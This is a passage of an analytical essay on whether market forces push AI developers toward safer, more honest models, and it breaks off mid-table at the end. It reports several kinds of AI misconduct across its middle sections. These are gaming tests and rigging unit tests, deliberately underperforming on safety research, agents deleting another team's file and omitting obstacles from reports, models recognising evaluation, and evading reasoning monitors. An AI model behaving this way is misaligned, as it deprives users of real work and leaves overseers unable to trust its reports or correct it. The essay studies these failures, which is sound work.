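Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now rewards abstention too. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the share of AA-Omniscience questions a model gets right counts for 10% of the index, and its success in avoiding guesses counts for 5%. For a model like Argon, one more right answer in 100 adds 0.1 points to the index, and one more wrong answer subtracts almost exactly as much. Guessing therefore helps the model's ranking only when the model is more than about 50% sure, whereas under ordinary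 marking any guess would help.

Most of the index measures things other than guessing, such as coding, office work and science, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall despite a guess rate of 59%. If it had guessed as rarely as Argon without losing any right answers, it would have gained about 2.75 points, almost enough to catch Claude Fable 5.2, which led it by 3 points. Even so, a developer with a limited number of engineers might well gain more by improving its model's coding.

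Penalizing guesses also makes less sense in coding than in questions of fact, because a programmer can run doubtful code to find out whether it works. The clerk can't test her 18% figure that way.

### When a wrong answer costs the buyer something

Kalai and colleagues' formula also applies to buyers. Suppose a correct legal precedent saves a lawyer $100 of research, while a made-up one that reaches the judge costs her $9,900 in penalties and lost work. The error costs 99 times what the right answer saves, so she should want the chatbot to abstain unless it is more than 99% sure. Someone settling an argument about an old film loses almost nothing from a wrong answer and should prefer a guess. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would let one model serve both users, because each could state how confident it must be before answering.

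The lawyer can also look up the precedent, which might take a few minutes. If she always does so, a false one wastes only those minutes, and she may prefer a chatbot that suggests ten possibilities to one that offers only the two it is sure of. This is a problem if we rely on demand to produce honest abstention. Buyers detect guesses most easily when checking is quick, but those guesses also do the least harm to a careful buyer. When checking is slow or difficult, buyers need abstention more and have more trouble telling whether they are getting it.

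Court filings are a good test of what happens when errors are costly, quickly discovered and traceable. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations, and a nonexistent case is easy to expose. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had recorded 1,598 American court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. It also reports that one court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The outlet is minor, and its headline appears to give Carbon the rate that belongs to Argon, so its other figures also deserve some caution.

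If the count is roughly right, the threat of punishment did not stop the practice from spreading. Part of the increase must come from more lawyers using AI and more people looking for its mistakes, and the tracker does not count lawyers who checked their citations in time. Courts punish the lawyer, not the company that made the chatbot. The chance of discovery in the reputation formula is high, but the developer loses money only if the lawyer blames the product and switches. She may instead blame herself for not checking, especially if the product came with a warning to check.

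Medicine meets fewer of these conditions. A pharmacist may catch an impossible dose the same day, but when a chatbot sounds too sure that a patient's headache is harmless, months may pass before anyone discovers the mistake. By then, neither the patient nor her doctor may remember the chatbot's answer. The harm can be much greater than a fine, but the developer is less likely to hear about it.

Firms that sell AI to lawyers seem to expect their customers to care about hallucinations. Harvey, which makes legal AI, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks in which work earns no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Most tests penalize hallucinations much less harshly. Harvey's test shows what a seller thinks good legal work requires, but it doesn't show that law firms pay more for it.

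Models that abstain don't obviously sell for more. Developers charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Google's standard price for both Gemini models was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, before a 50% launch discount. OpenAI charged $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which guessed more than five times as often as Carbon. The models differ in many other ways, and one can use far more tokens than another on the same task, so these prices don't measure what buyers would pay for fewer guesses. OpenAI's revenue also kept growing in the third quarter, after GPT-5.5's 86% guess rate became public, although customers may have been paying for the model's coding or using it with web search.

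A company could provide better evidence by selling two versions of the same model that differed only in how readily they said they did not know, and publishing how many customers chose and kept each one. Contracts that refunded customers for confident errors would also help, since the price customers paid for the guarantee would show how much they valued it. Either approach would have to cover tasks where the buyer eventually learns the right answer. That excludes a lot of what people ask chatbots, and some of the work businesses give to AI agents, where a failure can be hidden inside a finished product.

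## Do business customers demand safety that consumers do not?

The payroll clerk's employer can judge some AI products much better than she can. Suppose it wants a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, to maintain its payroll software. Before signing a contract, it can test competing agents on last year's bug reports, for which its engineers already know the right fixes. After signing, it can count how many of the agent's changes the engineers have to redo. If the results are poor, it can switch suppliers, and losing a $500,000 contract matters more to a developer than losing a $20 subscription.

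The employer also has more reason to care because it may have to pay for the AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger received about C$800, but an airline that gives the same wrong answer to thousands of people could owe much more.

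Large companies have most of these advantages, but a dental practice with six employees probably chooses software much as the clerk does. Even in a large company, the manager who picks the agent may want something slightly different from what the company needs. If her boss judges her by how many bugs her team closes, Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that she will care less about whether the fixes last.

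### Passing the test without doing the work

Programmers check code with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose a payroll program must pay time and a half after 40 hours, and one test checks that 45 hours at $20 an hour comes to $950. An agent that fails to get the overtime rule working could write code that returns $950 whenever the hours are 45. The code would pass the test, but anyone who worked 50 hours would get the wrong pay. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that passing unit tests is only a proxy for working code. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to pass them in ways nobody wanted. This is the same kind of reward hacking as the Meta chatbot's goodbyes.

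Programmers complained about such tricks in early 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes returned the expected test values instead of solving the problem, or edited the tests. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* recalls that Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 were both exceptionally prone to reward hacking at the same time. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 that May, it advertised that the new models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks especially open to them, so it evidently thought customers would care.

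Progress since then has been uneven. The news site Forkast reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden "flag" without breaking the rules or leaving the system it is supposed to attack. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models did not admit cheating when asked afterwards. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

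The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that training techniques, not just raw capability, substantially affect how much a model cheats. If so, developers can reduce cheating when they have enough reason to.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Customers probably welcomed the improvement, but it is hard to credit their complaints about bad code for it. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident informed the test, and that incident was a public embarrassment that harmed another company.

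### An independent measure of cheating

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

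| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain, since plausible values for Opus 5.5 range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error can't explain a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

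The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell a great deal to businesses. Anthropic and Google also seem to have improved. Claude Opus's cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5, and all the Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though that comparison is not like for like because Flash is Google's name for its cheaper, faster models. These results are roughly what we would expect if business customers punished cheating, but Google sells to businesses too, and no customer could have consulted the tracker before December. Until then, buyers could reward a low rate only if they noticed the difference in their own work or trusted what the developers told them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public safety data come from developers'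 own evaluations.

Which model is safest for a company depends on how the company uses it. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. A company whose agent opens emails from strangers might sensibly choose one of them over a model that cheats less.

### What the employer would notice

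During a trial, the employer might not notice even a tenfold difference in how often two agents cheat. Gray Swan's rates come from scenarios built to test for cheating, and most ordinary tasks probably offer less opportunity. Suppose one task in 50 contains a tempting shortcut, and that one agent takes it 8% of the time and the other 0.8%. A trial of 200 tasks would include about four such shortcuts. The employer should expect about 0.3 cheats from the first agent and 0.03 from the second, so it would probably see none from either. Over 10,000 tasks it should expect 16 cheats from the first and 1.6 from the second, but it would have to check all the work carefully to find them.

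Checking is difficult too. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni therefore plants a known shortcut in each task, so that a program can detect whether the agent uses it. With 200 such tasks, the employer should expect 16 cheats from the first agent and 1.6 from the second, which is enough to tell them apart. A bank could afford to build such a test, but few companies are likely to.

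An agent may also behave better if it recognises it is being tested. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its tests less useful. The employer's old bug reports would probably look more realistic than a safety test, but a planted shortcut might show the agent that it is being tested.

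Public complaints suggest which failures customers notice most easily. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from programmers' forums. Of these, 622 describe destructive actions and only 45 describe tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them into categories. Destructive actions may be more common than test tampering, but they are also much easier to notice. A programmer soon notices that an agent has deleted her files, but she may have to read the code to see that it rigged a test.

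A company that catches one AI agent cheating may still fail to stop others from doing the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Many companies would set the same acceptance rule and keep a similar record, so a company that rejects a cheat should probably also remove it from any record other agents can read.

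### Work that is incomplete or deliberately worse

Customers have more trouble noticing what an agent leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If the employer asks for a report on overtime at its twelve branches and the file for one branch is missing, an agent might total the other eleven without mentioning the missing file. The total would then be wrong but look complete.

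GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so a model can be unusually honest in one way and less honest than its predecessor in another. Astra also often guesses when it does not know the answer. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Customers who build their own agents with the model may therefore get worse reports than those who use it through Codex, and may not know they need similar instructions.

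*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a problem that a customer would have almost no chance of finding. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. OpenAI's staff had seen Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, but the company's automatic monitors mostly missed this.

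OpenAI measured the gap in performance by giving the model matched tasks under two descriptions. The experiment concerned an unusual kind of work, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so there is no reason to think payroll software has the same problem. If it did, the employer's usual checks would not reveal it, because a customer normally has one task and gets one result, and will probably blame a poor result on the difficulty of the task.

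### Price, capability and safety

Businesses can have good financial reasons to avoid agents that cheat, especially those that cheat most often. If one task in 50 offers a tempting shortcut and each cheat costs the employer $500 to find and repair, cheating adds an average of $0.08 per task for an agent that takes 0.8% of the shortcuts, $0.80 for one that takes 8%, and $6.28 for one that takes 62.8%.

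| Cheating rate when tempted | Cheats per 10,000 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | $0.08 |
| 8% | 16 | $0.80 |
| 62.8% | 125.6 | $6.28 |

The employer should pay up to $6.20 more per task for the best agent than for the worst, but only 72 cents more than for the middle one. If the middle agent is a dollar cheaper per task, or enough better at difficult bugs, the employer should choose it despite its cheating. If the employer traces only a quarter of the damage to the agent, it will pay at most 18 cents more for the best agent than for the middle one. Business demand could therefore drive out agents that cheat constantly but do little to improve fairly good ones.

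Researchers could run a conjoint study, asking purchasing managers to choose between hypothetical agents that differ in price, skill and cheating rate, and then calculate how much extra the managers would pay for each improvement. Public research of this kind on AI agents seems to be scarce, and the available evidence mixes safety with other reasons for choosing a model. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes praise from the trading firm Jane Street, which tested the model on internal benchmarks and liked its capability and the reduced need for rework. Less rework could mean fewer rigged tests or better programming, and OpenAI chose to publish the testimonial.

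Surveys of businesses have tended to distinguish price from capability more clearly than they distinguish safety from either. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that companies cared more about a model's performance than its price. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and the market has changed a lot since the survey. If switching is still that rare, an employer's threat to take its contract elsewhere is weaker than it seems.

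Companies also use the word "safety" for things that have little to do with how a model behaves. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned that AI developers get access to their customers' proprietary data (ITPro, *A company should be able to use a model without giving up*). He has also urged companies to make sure they can replace their main model (The Stack, *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*), days after the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to its two best models. A business might pay a lot for confidentiality and a reliable supply, and a developer could provide both without making its model more honest.

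### Controlling a model without trusting it

In October 2026 Nadella argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks, much as they treat employees with access to important systems. Like any capable insider, a model can do harm without being malicious, by making a mistake or falling under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists his principles, which include keeping tamper-proof records of the model's actions, never relying on one model to check its own work, and ensuring that an authorised person can stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wrote that customers remain responsible even when a supplier gives them assurances.

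Microsoft would benefit if companies took Nadella's advice, because it sells much of the software they would use to follow it. The advice is still sensible, and it shows that a large business customer can demand controls that an individual would be unlikely to request. But *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment, which is how to make a model reliably pursue what people intend. A company that follows the advice buys protection from a badly behaved model, so it might pay less for a well-behaved one. If good controls halved the cost of each cheat, the 72 cents in the example would fall to 36.

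Controls also work better against some failures than others. Restricting an agent's access can prevent it from deleting another team's file, but not the $950 trick, because the employer has to let a coding agent write code.

Nadella's demand for visible reasoning may be especially hard to satisfy. He calls it "non-negotiable", although he accepts that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect what it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to try. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Buyers therefore got a model that behaves better but is harder to supervise.

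### Insurers and certificates

Insurers helped car buyers compare safety by paying for independent crash tests, and they could in principle help businesses compare AI agents. Suppose an insurer expected a company to lose $50,000 a year through one agent's mistakes and $10,000 through another's. If it charged $40,000 less to cover the second agent, the finance director could see what that agent's greater reliability was worth, even if nobody in the company knew how to measure reliability.

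Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses the AI, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the exclusion applies whether or not the company chose its model well, so it doesn't reward a good choice.

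To charge different prices for different models, an insurer would need to know how often each one causes a loss, but developers may replace a model before enough insurance claims have come in. Developers' statements are a poor substitute. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised statements about risk that others can cleanly verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra is writing about the danger that humans lose control of AI, which produces no useful history of insurance claims. Insurers should find it easier to price everyday mistakes such as payroll errors.

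Certification faces a similar problem. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate can show that a developer has procedures for assessing risk, but not how often its latest model rigs a test. Certifying the model itself would require a test that everyone accepted. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a statement that one model is safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a particular set of tests, and that good tests are hard to build.

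OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. An outside certifier could run the tests and many of the audits but would need the developer's cooperation to see what happened in training.

### Does safety work earn back its cost?

People who expect more from the market argue that businesses pay for reliability and control, so safety work is part of making a good product. Coding agents are a strong example. Programmers discovered that models were rigging tests, complained, and soon got models that did it less. Cursor's engineers also had a commercial reason to stop Composer from issuing invalid commands, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that wastes its turns. A developer can probably earn back much of what it spends on preventing failures that create rework.

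The sales evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026 despite METR's finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, though customers may not have known about the finding or may have seen little cheating in their own work. OpenAI also released the much better behaved GPT-6 Astra before the quarter ended, so the quarter's revenue can't show how buyers responded to either model.

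Complaints can also lead a developer to penalise only the cheating that customers catch, which may produce a model whose cheating is harder to catch. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that models might learn to hide reward hacking for this reason, and that companies may not find robust solutions on their own. Complaints would fall whether the model cheated less or hid its cheating better. To tell which had happened, the developer would have to keep looking for cheats that no customer had reported.

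Contracts give an AI developer less reason to look for damage outside the customer's business. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, the team that gained free space and the team that lost a file worked for the same company, so somebody there would eventually connect the missing file with the agent. If the file had belonged to someone outside the company, the customer would have got its free space and had no reason to complain.

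## Does competition between AI companies help?

The payroll clerk can show her houseplant plan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a single evening. If she leaves a flattering chatbot for a franker one, the company that lost her has a reason to make its chatbot franker. But companies could also try to win her by having their chatbots praise the plan more warmly than their rivals' do. Economists and computer scientists have built models that support each possibility.

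### How biased advisers can end up honest

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest formal case for competition. It does not assume that any AI company wants what its users want. In one example, a doctor chooses treatments using AIs from drug companies, each of which wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug.

Suppose company A makes drug A and company B makes drug B. Each drug is right for half of the patients, and the doctor cannot tell which half without help. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient, and the wrong one is worth nothing. Each company values the patient's benefit as much as the doctor does, but also gets 14 points whenever she prescribes its drug. If company A had the only chatbot, the chatbot would recommend drug A for every patient.

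| Chatbot the doctor uses | Average benefit to patient | Average value to company A | Average value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| Recommends the right drug | 10 | 17 | 17 |

Company A would lose 2 points per patient by offering an honest chatbot, but company B would gain 12 by offering one and winning the doctor over. B might prefer to offer a chatbot that was only a little better than A's and leaned towards drug B. A could then win the doctor back with a more honest one, and the companies would have no reason to stop outdoing each other until every patient got the right drug.

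The argument works because the average of the two companies' interests matches the doctor's. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one company gets the 14 points, so their average value is always the patient's benefit plus 7. Whenever an honest chatbot would help the patient, it would also help the companies on average, so at least one of them would gain by offering it.

Collina and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of companies, as long as some weighted mixture of their interests comes close to the user's. If the mixture is always within *ε* of the user's interests on a scale from 0 to 1, a user who tries all the chatbots and picks the best does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. For example, if *ε* is 0.03, she does at most 0.06 worse.

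Combining the companies' interests doesn't work if they share a bias. If some patients would do best with no drug, both companies lose a sale by saying so, and no weighting of their interests corrects for that. Flattery may be a shared bias too. If every company earns more when its users feel encouraged, adding another company with the same incentive doesn't help. One company without that incentive would be enough, provided users could recognise that its chatbot was better.

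Collina and colleagues tested how close a mixture can come by having a language model rate films under 100 differently worded instructions and comparing the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mixture had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version. All 100 versions were the same model with different prompts, and no commercial interests were involved. The test therefore shows that varied mistakes can offset each other, but not whether companies' commercial interests do.

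Advisers with opposite biases also have to take each other into account. In another example, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor says everyone is guilty, and the defence lawyer says that all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones are innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no more often than if she convicted everyone. She learns the truth only if the lawyers respond to each other.

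All of these results assume that the doctor knows how each chatbot behaves, draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her and chooses accordingly. If she could not tell an honest chatbot from one that always recommended drug B, company B would have no reason to be honest. A doctor using its biased chatbot would be worth 19 points per patient to the company, compared with 17 if the chatbot were honest.

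### One chatbot for everyone, or one for each user

The doctor is the only customer in that example. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users with different interests, and finds that the outcome depends on whether companies can treat them differently. If they can, and a version of the mixture condition holds for each user, competition lets each one do nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the relevant companies know.

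This protection can disappear if each company has to offer the same chatbot to everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben can each order from one of 20 suppliers, only one of which is reliable, or from nobody. Each gets 1 point for choosing the reliable supplier, 0 for choosing any other and 0.1 for ordering from nobody. Two AI companies know which supplier is reliable. The first gets 1 point if Ana chooses correctly and 2 points if Ben orders from nobody, perhaps because it has invested in Ana's business and Ben is her competitor. The second has the opposite interests.

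If both chatbots keep quiet, Ana and Ben order from nobody, since a guess is worth only 0.05 on average, and each company gets 2 points. If either chatbot names the reliable supplier, Ana and Ben both hear it, and the company that revealed it gets only 1 point, so neither company reveals it. With personalised chatbots, the first company could tell Ana alone and get 3 points, and the second could do the same for Ben. Once both have done so, Ana and Ben know the answer, and each company gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would have had without personalisation.

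ChatGPT and its main rivals can already adapt to what they remember about a user, so the more encouraging result may fit them better, but only if Ana can recognise which chatbot serves her best. She may find that hard, because a company that knows her well can tailor its flattery to her as easily as its advice.

Users can also lose when competition makes products more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose AI models from a common pool to attract users. In one example, there are two equally large groups of users. The first group scores one model 0.90 and another 0.85, while the second group scores them 0.35 and 0.80. Two platforms each adopt a different model, each group uses the platform it prefers, and the average score is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

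A third model that scored 0.92 with the first group and 0.76 with the second would leave the second group worse off. The platform serving the first group would adopt it to serve those users slightly better. The other platform would then earn more by adopting it too and sharing both groups than by serving the second group alone. The second group's score would drop from 0.80 to 0.76, and neither platform would have a reason to bring the old model back.

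The loss in this example is tiny, and Wei and colleagues constructed the example to show that more choice does not always help. Their scores measure how well a model fits users' preferences, not whether its answers are true, so a more flattering model would raise the measured welfare of users who enjoyed flattery.

### When rivals sell agreement

News companies faced this problem long before AI companies did. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, though they also dislike blatant distortion. If *a* is the strength of their taste for confirmation and *c* the strength of their dislike of distortion, the report that pleases a reader most is:

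report = (*a* × belief + *c* × data) / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose all readers believe the economy is growing by 4%, the data show 2%, and *a* and *c* are equal. A newspaper with no competitors slants its story to give the impression of 3%. If a second newspaper opens, both do the same. Competition forces them to cut their prices, but neither moves closer to the truth, because that would please its readers less.

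Competition makes each newspaper more slanted when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs about the economy are spread evenly between a 2% contraction and 2% growth, and the data show no change. A single newspaper reports no change, to keep all its readers. If there are two newspapers, one slants its stories towards a 3% contraction and the other towards 3% growth, which are both more extreme than any reader's belief. Their stories give the impression of a 1.5% contraction and 1.5% growth. The newspapers move this far apart because they have less need to compete on price when they differ more.

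Yet a reader who buys both newspapers can work out the truth. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant the news only by leaving facts out. One omits the bad news and the other omits the good news, so together they report everything. For this reader, disagreement among the public improves accuracy more than competition does.

A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, but a chatbot can write a different answer for each user. Each user is like a town where everybody shares one belief, so rival chatbots have reason to slant the same way. The clerk may ask three chatbots about her plan and get encouraging answers that all leave out the same objections. Chatbots can also invent facts, which makes comparing them less reliable than comparing the newspapers in the model.

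This account fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that all 54 AI models they tested favoured the user's leaning, and that this tendency has not increased significantly since 2024. The newspaper model likewise predicts that when readers agree with each other, all rival papers will be slanted, but competition will not make them more so.

Personalisation protects users in the model where the doctor and Ana choose the chatbot that leads to the best decisions, but it isolates them in the model where newspaper readers choose the paper they most enjoy.

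### Training a model to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions. In one of the two training methods, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

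The table shows the results of that method. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether each text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
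| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80. The paper's abstract is more dramatic, citing a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods.

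The results depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, income and education, misrepresentation in sales rose again, and so did populist rhetoric in elections. But on average, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama and one from the original. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers, so the improvement in persuasion carried over to people. But they never received a product, so they could not discover that a case was not silicone and send it back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise invented claims, and that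 training on their feedback might produce less deception.

The experiment also did not vary how many companies were competing. Each model's text competed against other versions of itself, and a company with no rivals could train a model to sell in the same way. The results are good evidence that rewarding a model for approval can make it less truthful, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that adding a competitor makes the problem worse.

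### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

Competing companies do not all want the same thing from their users, because they earn money in different ways. Suppose it costs a company 10 cents to answer another 50 messages. If the customer pays a flat $20 a month, the company gains only if those messages make her more likely to renew. If it sells advertising, it gains as soon as the advertisements beside them bring in more than 10 cents. If it charges by usage, it gains whenever the fee exceeds the cost, even if most of the messages were a waste of time. The customer may notice the waste when she gets the bill, though.

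Even a subscription gives a company some reason to prolong conversations. In this example, the company recovers the cost of the 50 messages if they raise the customer's chance of renewing by half a percentage point. OpenAI set its Code Orange target for more daily users in October 2025, before ChatGPT showed ads.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and began the test in the United States in February, on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would remain free of advertising, and publicised the decision with commercials around the Super Bowl. It also promised to explain its reasons if it ever reversed the decision.

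Users can easily check whether Claude shows advertisements, but they would find it much harder to check whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers, since a biased recommendation can look just like an honest one. An outside tester could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. The comparison would still miss a change that OpenAI made for every account, such as training the model to keep people talking.

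Advertisers would not necessarily cancel out each other's influence as the two drug companies did. If the clerk started her business, she would need boxes, labels and a delivery service, and the companies that sell them would pay to reach her. Hardly anyone would pay to advertise the benefits of staying in payroll. Keeping advertisements separate from answers reduces this danger, but OpenAI still earns more from a user who is planning to buy something.

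Advertising has not caused an obvious loss of ChatGPT users, whose weekly number rose by about half between autumn 2025 and December 2026. But the product also improved a great deal over that period, and it might have grown faster without advertisements. A rise in Claude's users after the Super Bowl would not have shown how much people valued Anthropic's promise either, because the commercials also introduced Claude to many people who had never heard of it. OpenAI could measure the effect of advertisements much better with an A/B test that withheld them from some users.

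So far, how a company makes money does not predict how much its chatbot flatters people. In Klem and Peters' tests, the consumer version of Google's Gemini was slightly less sycophantic than Claude, although Google earns most of its money from advertising. ChatGPT was more sycophantic than either, but OpenAI had problems with flattery well before it introduced advertising. Four chatbots are too few to separate the effect of revenue from other differences between the companies.

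### What users find out afterwards

The models disagree about competition largely because they assume different things about what users learn. In one, the doctor knows how well each chatbot would serve her before she chooses. In another, newspaper readers judge a story by how much they like it, whatever later turns out to be true. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models an intermediate case, in which readers want the truth but may or may not discover it later.

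Even these readers can push a news company towards bias. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, people judge a source's quality by what they already believe. A company that wants a reputation for accuracy may therefore avoid reporting something it thinks is true if its audience will find it implausible.

The clerk's reasoning could have the same effect. Suppose she is 90% sure that her plan will work. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert, which is right 95% of the time, or a guesser, which is right half the time. She takes its answer at face value and applies the rules of probability correctly. The table shows the probability she then assigns to the chatbot being an expert.

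| Chatbot's answer | Before she knows the outcome | If the plan succeeds | If the plan fails |
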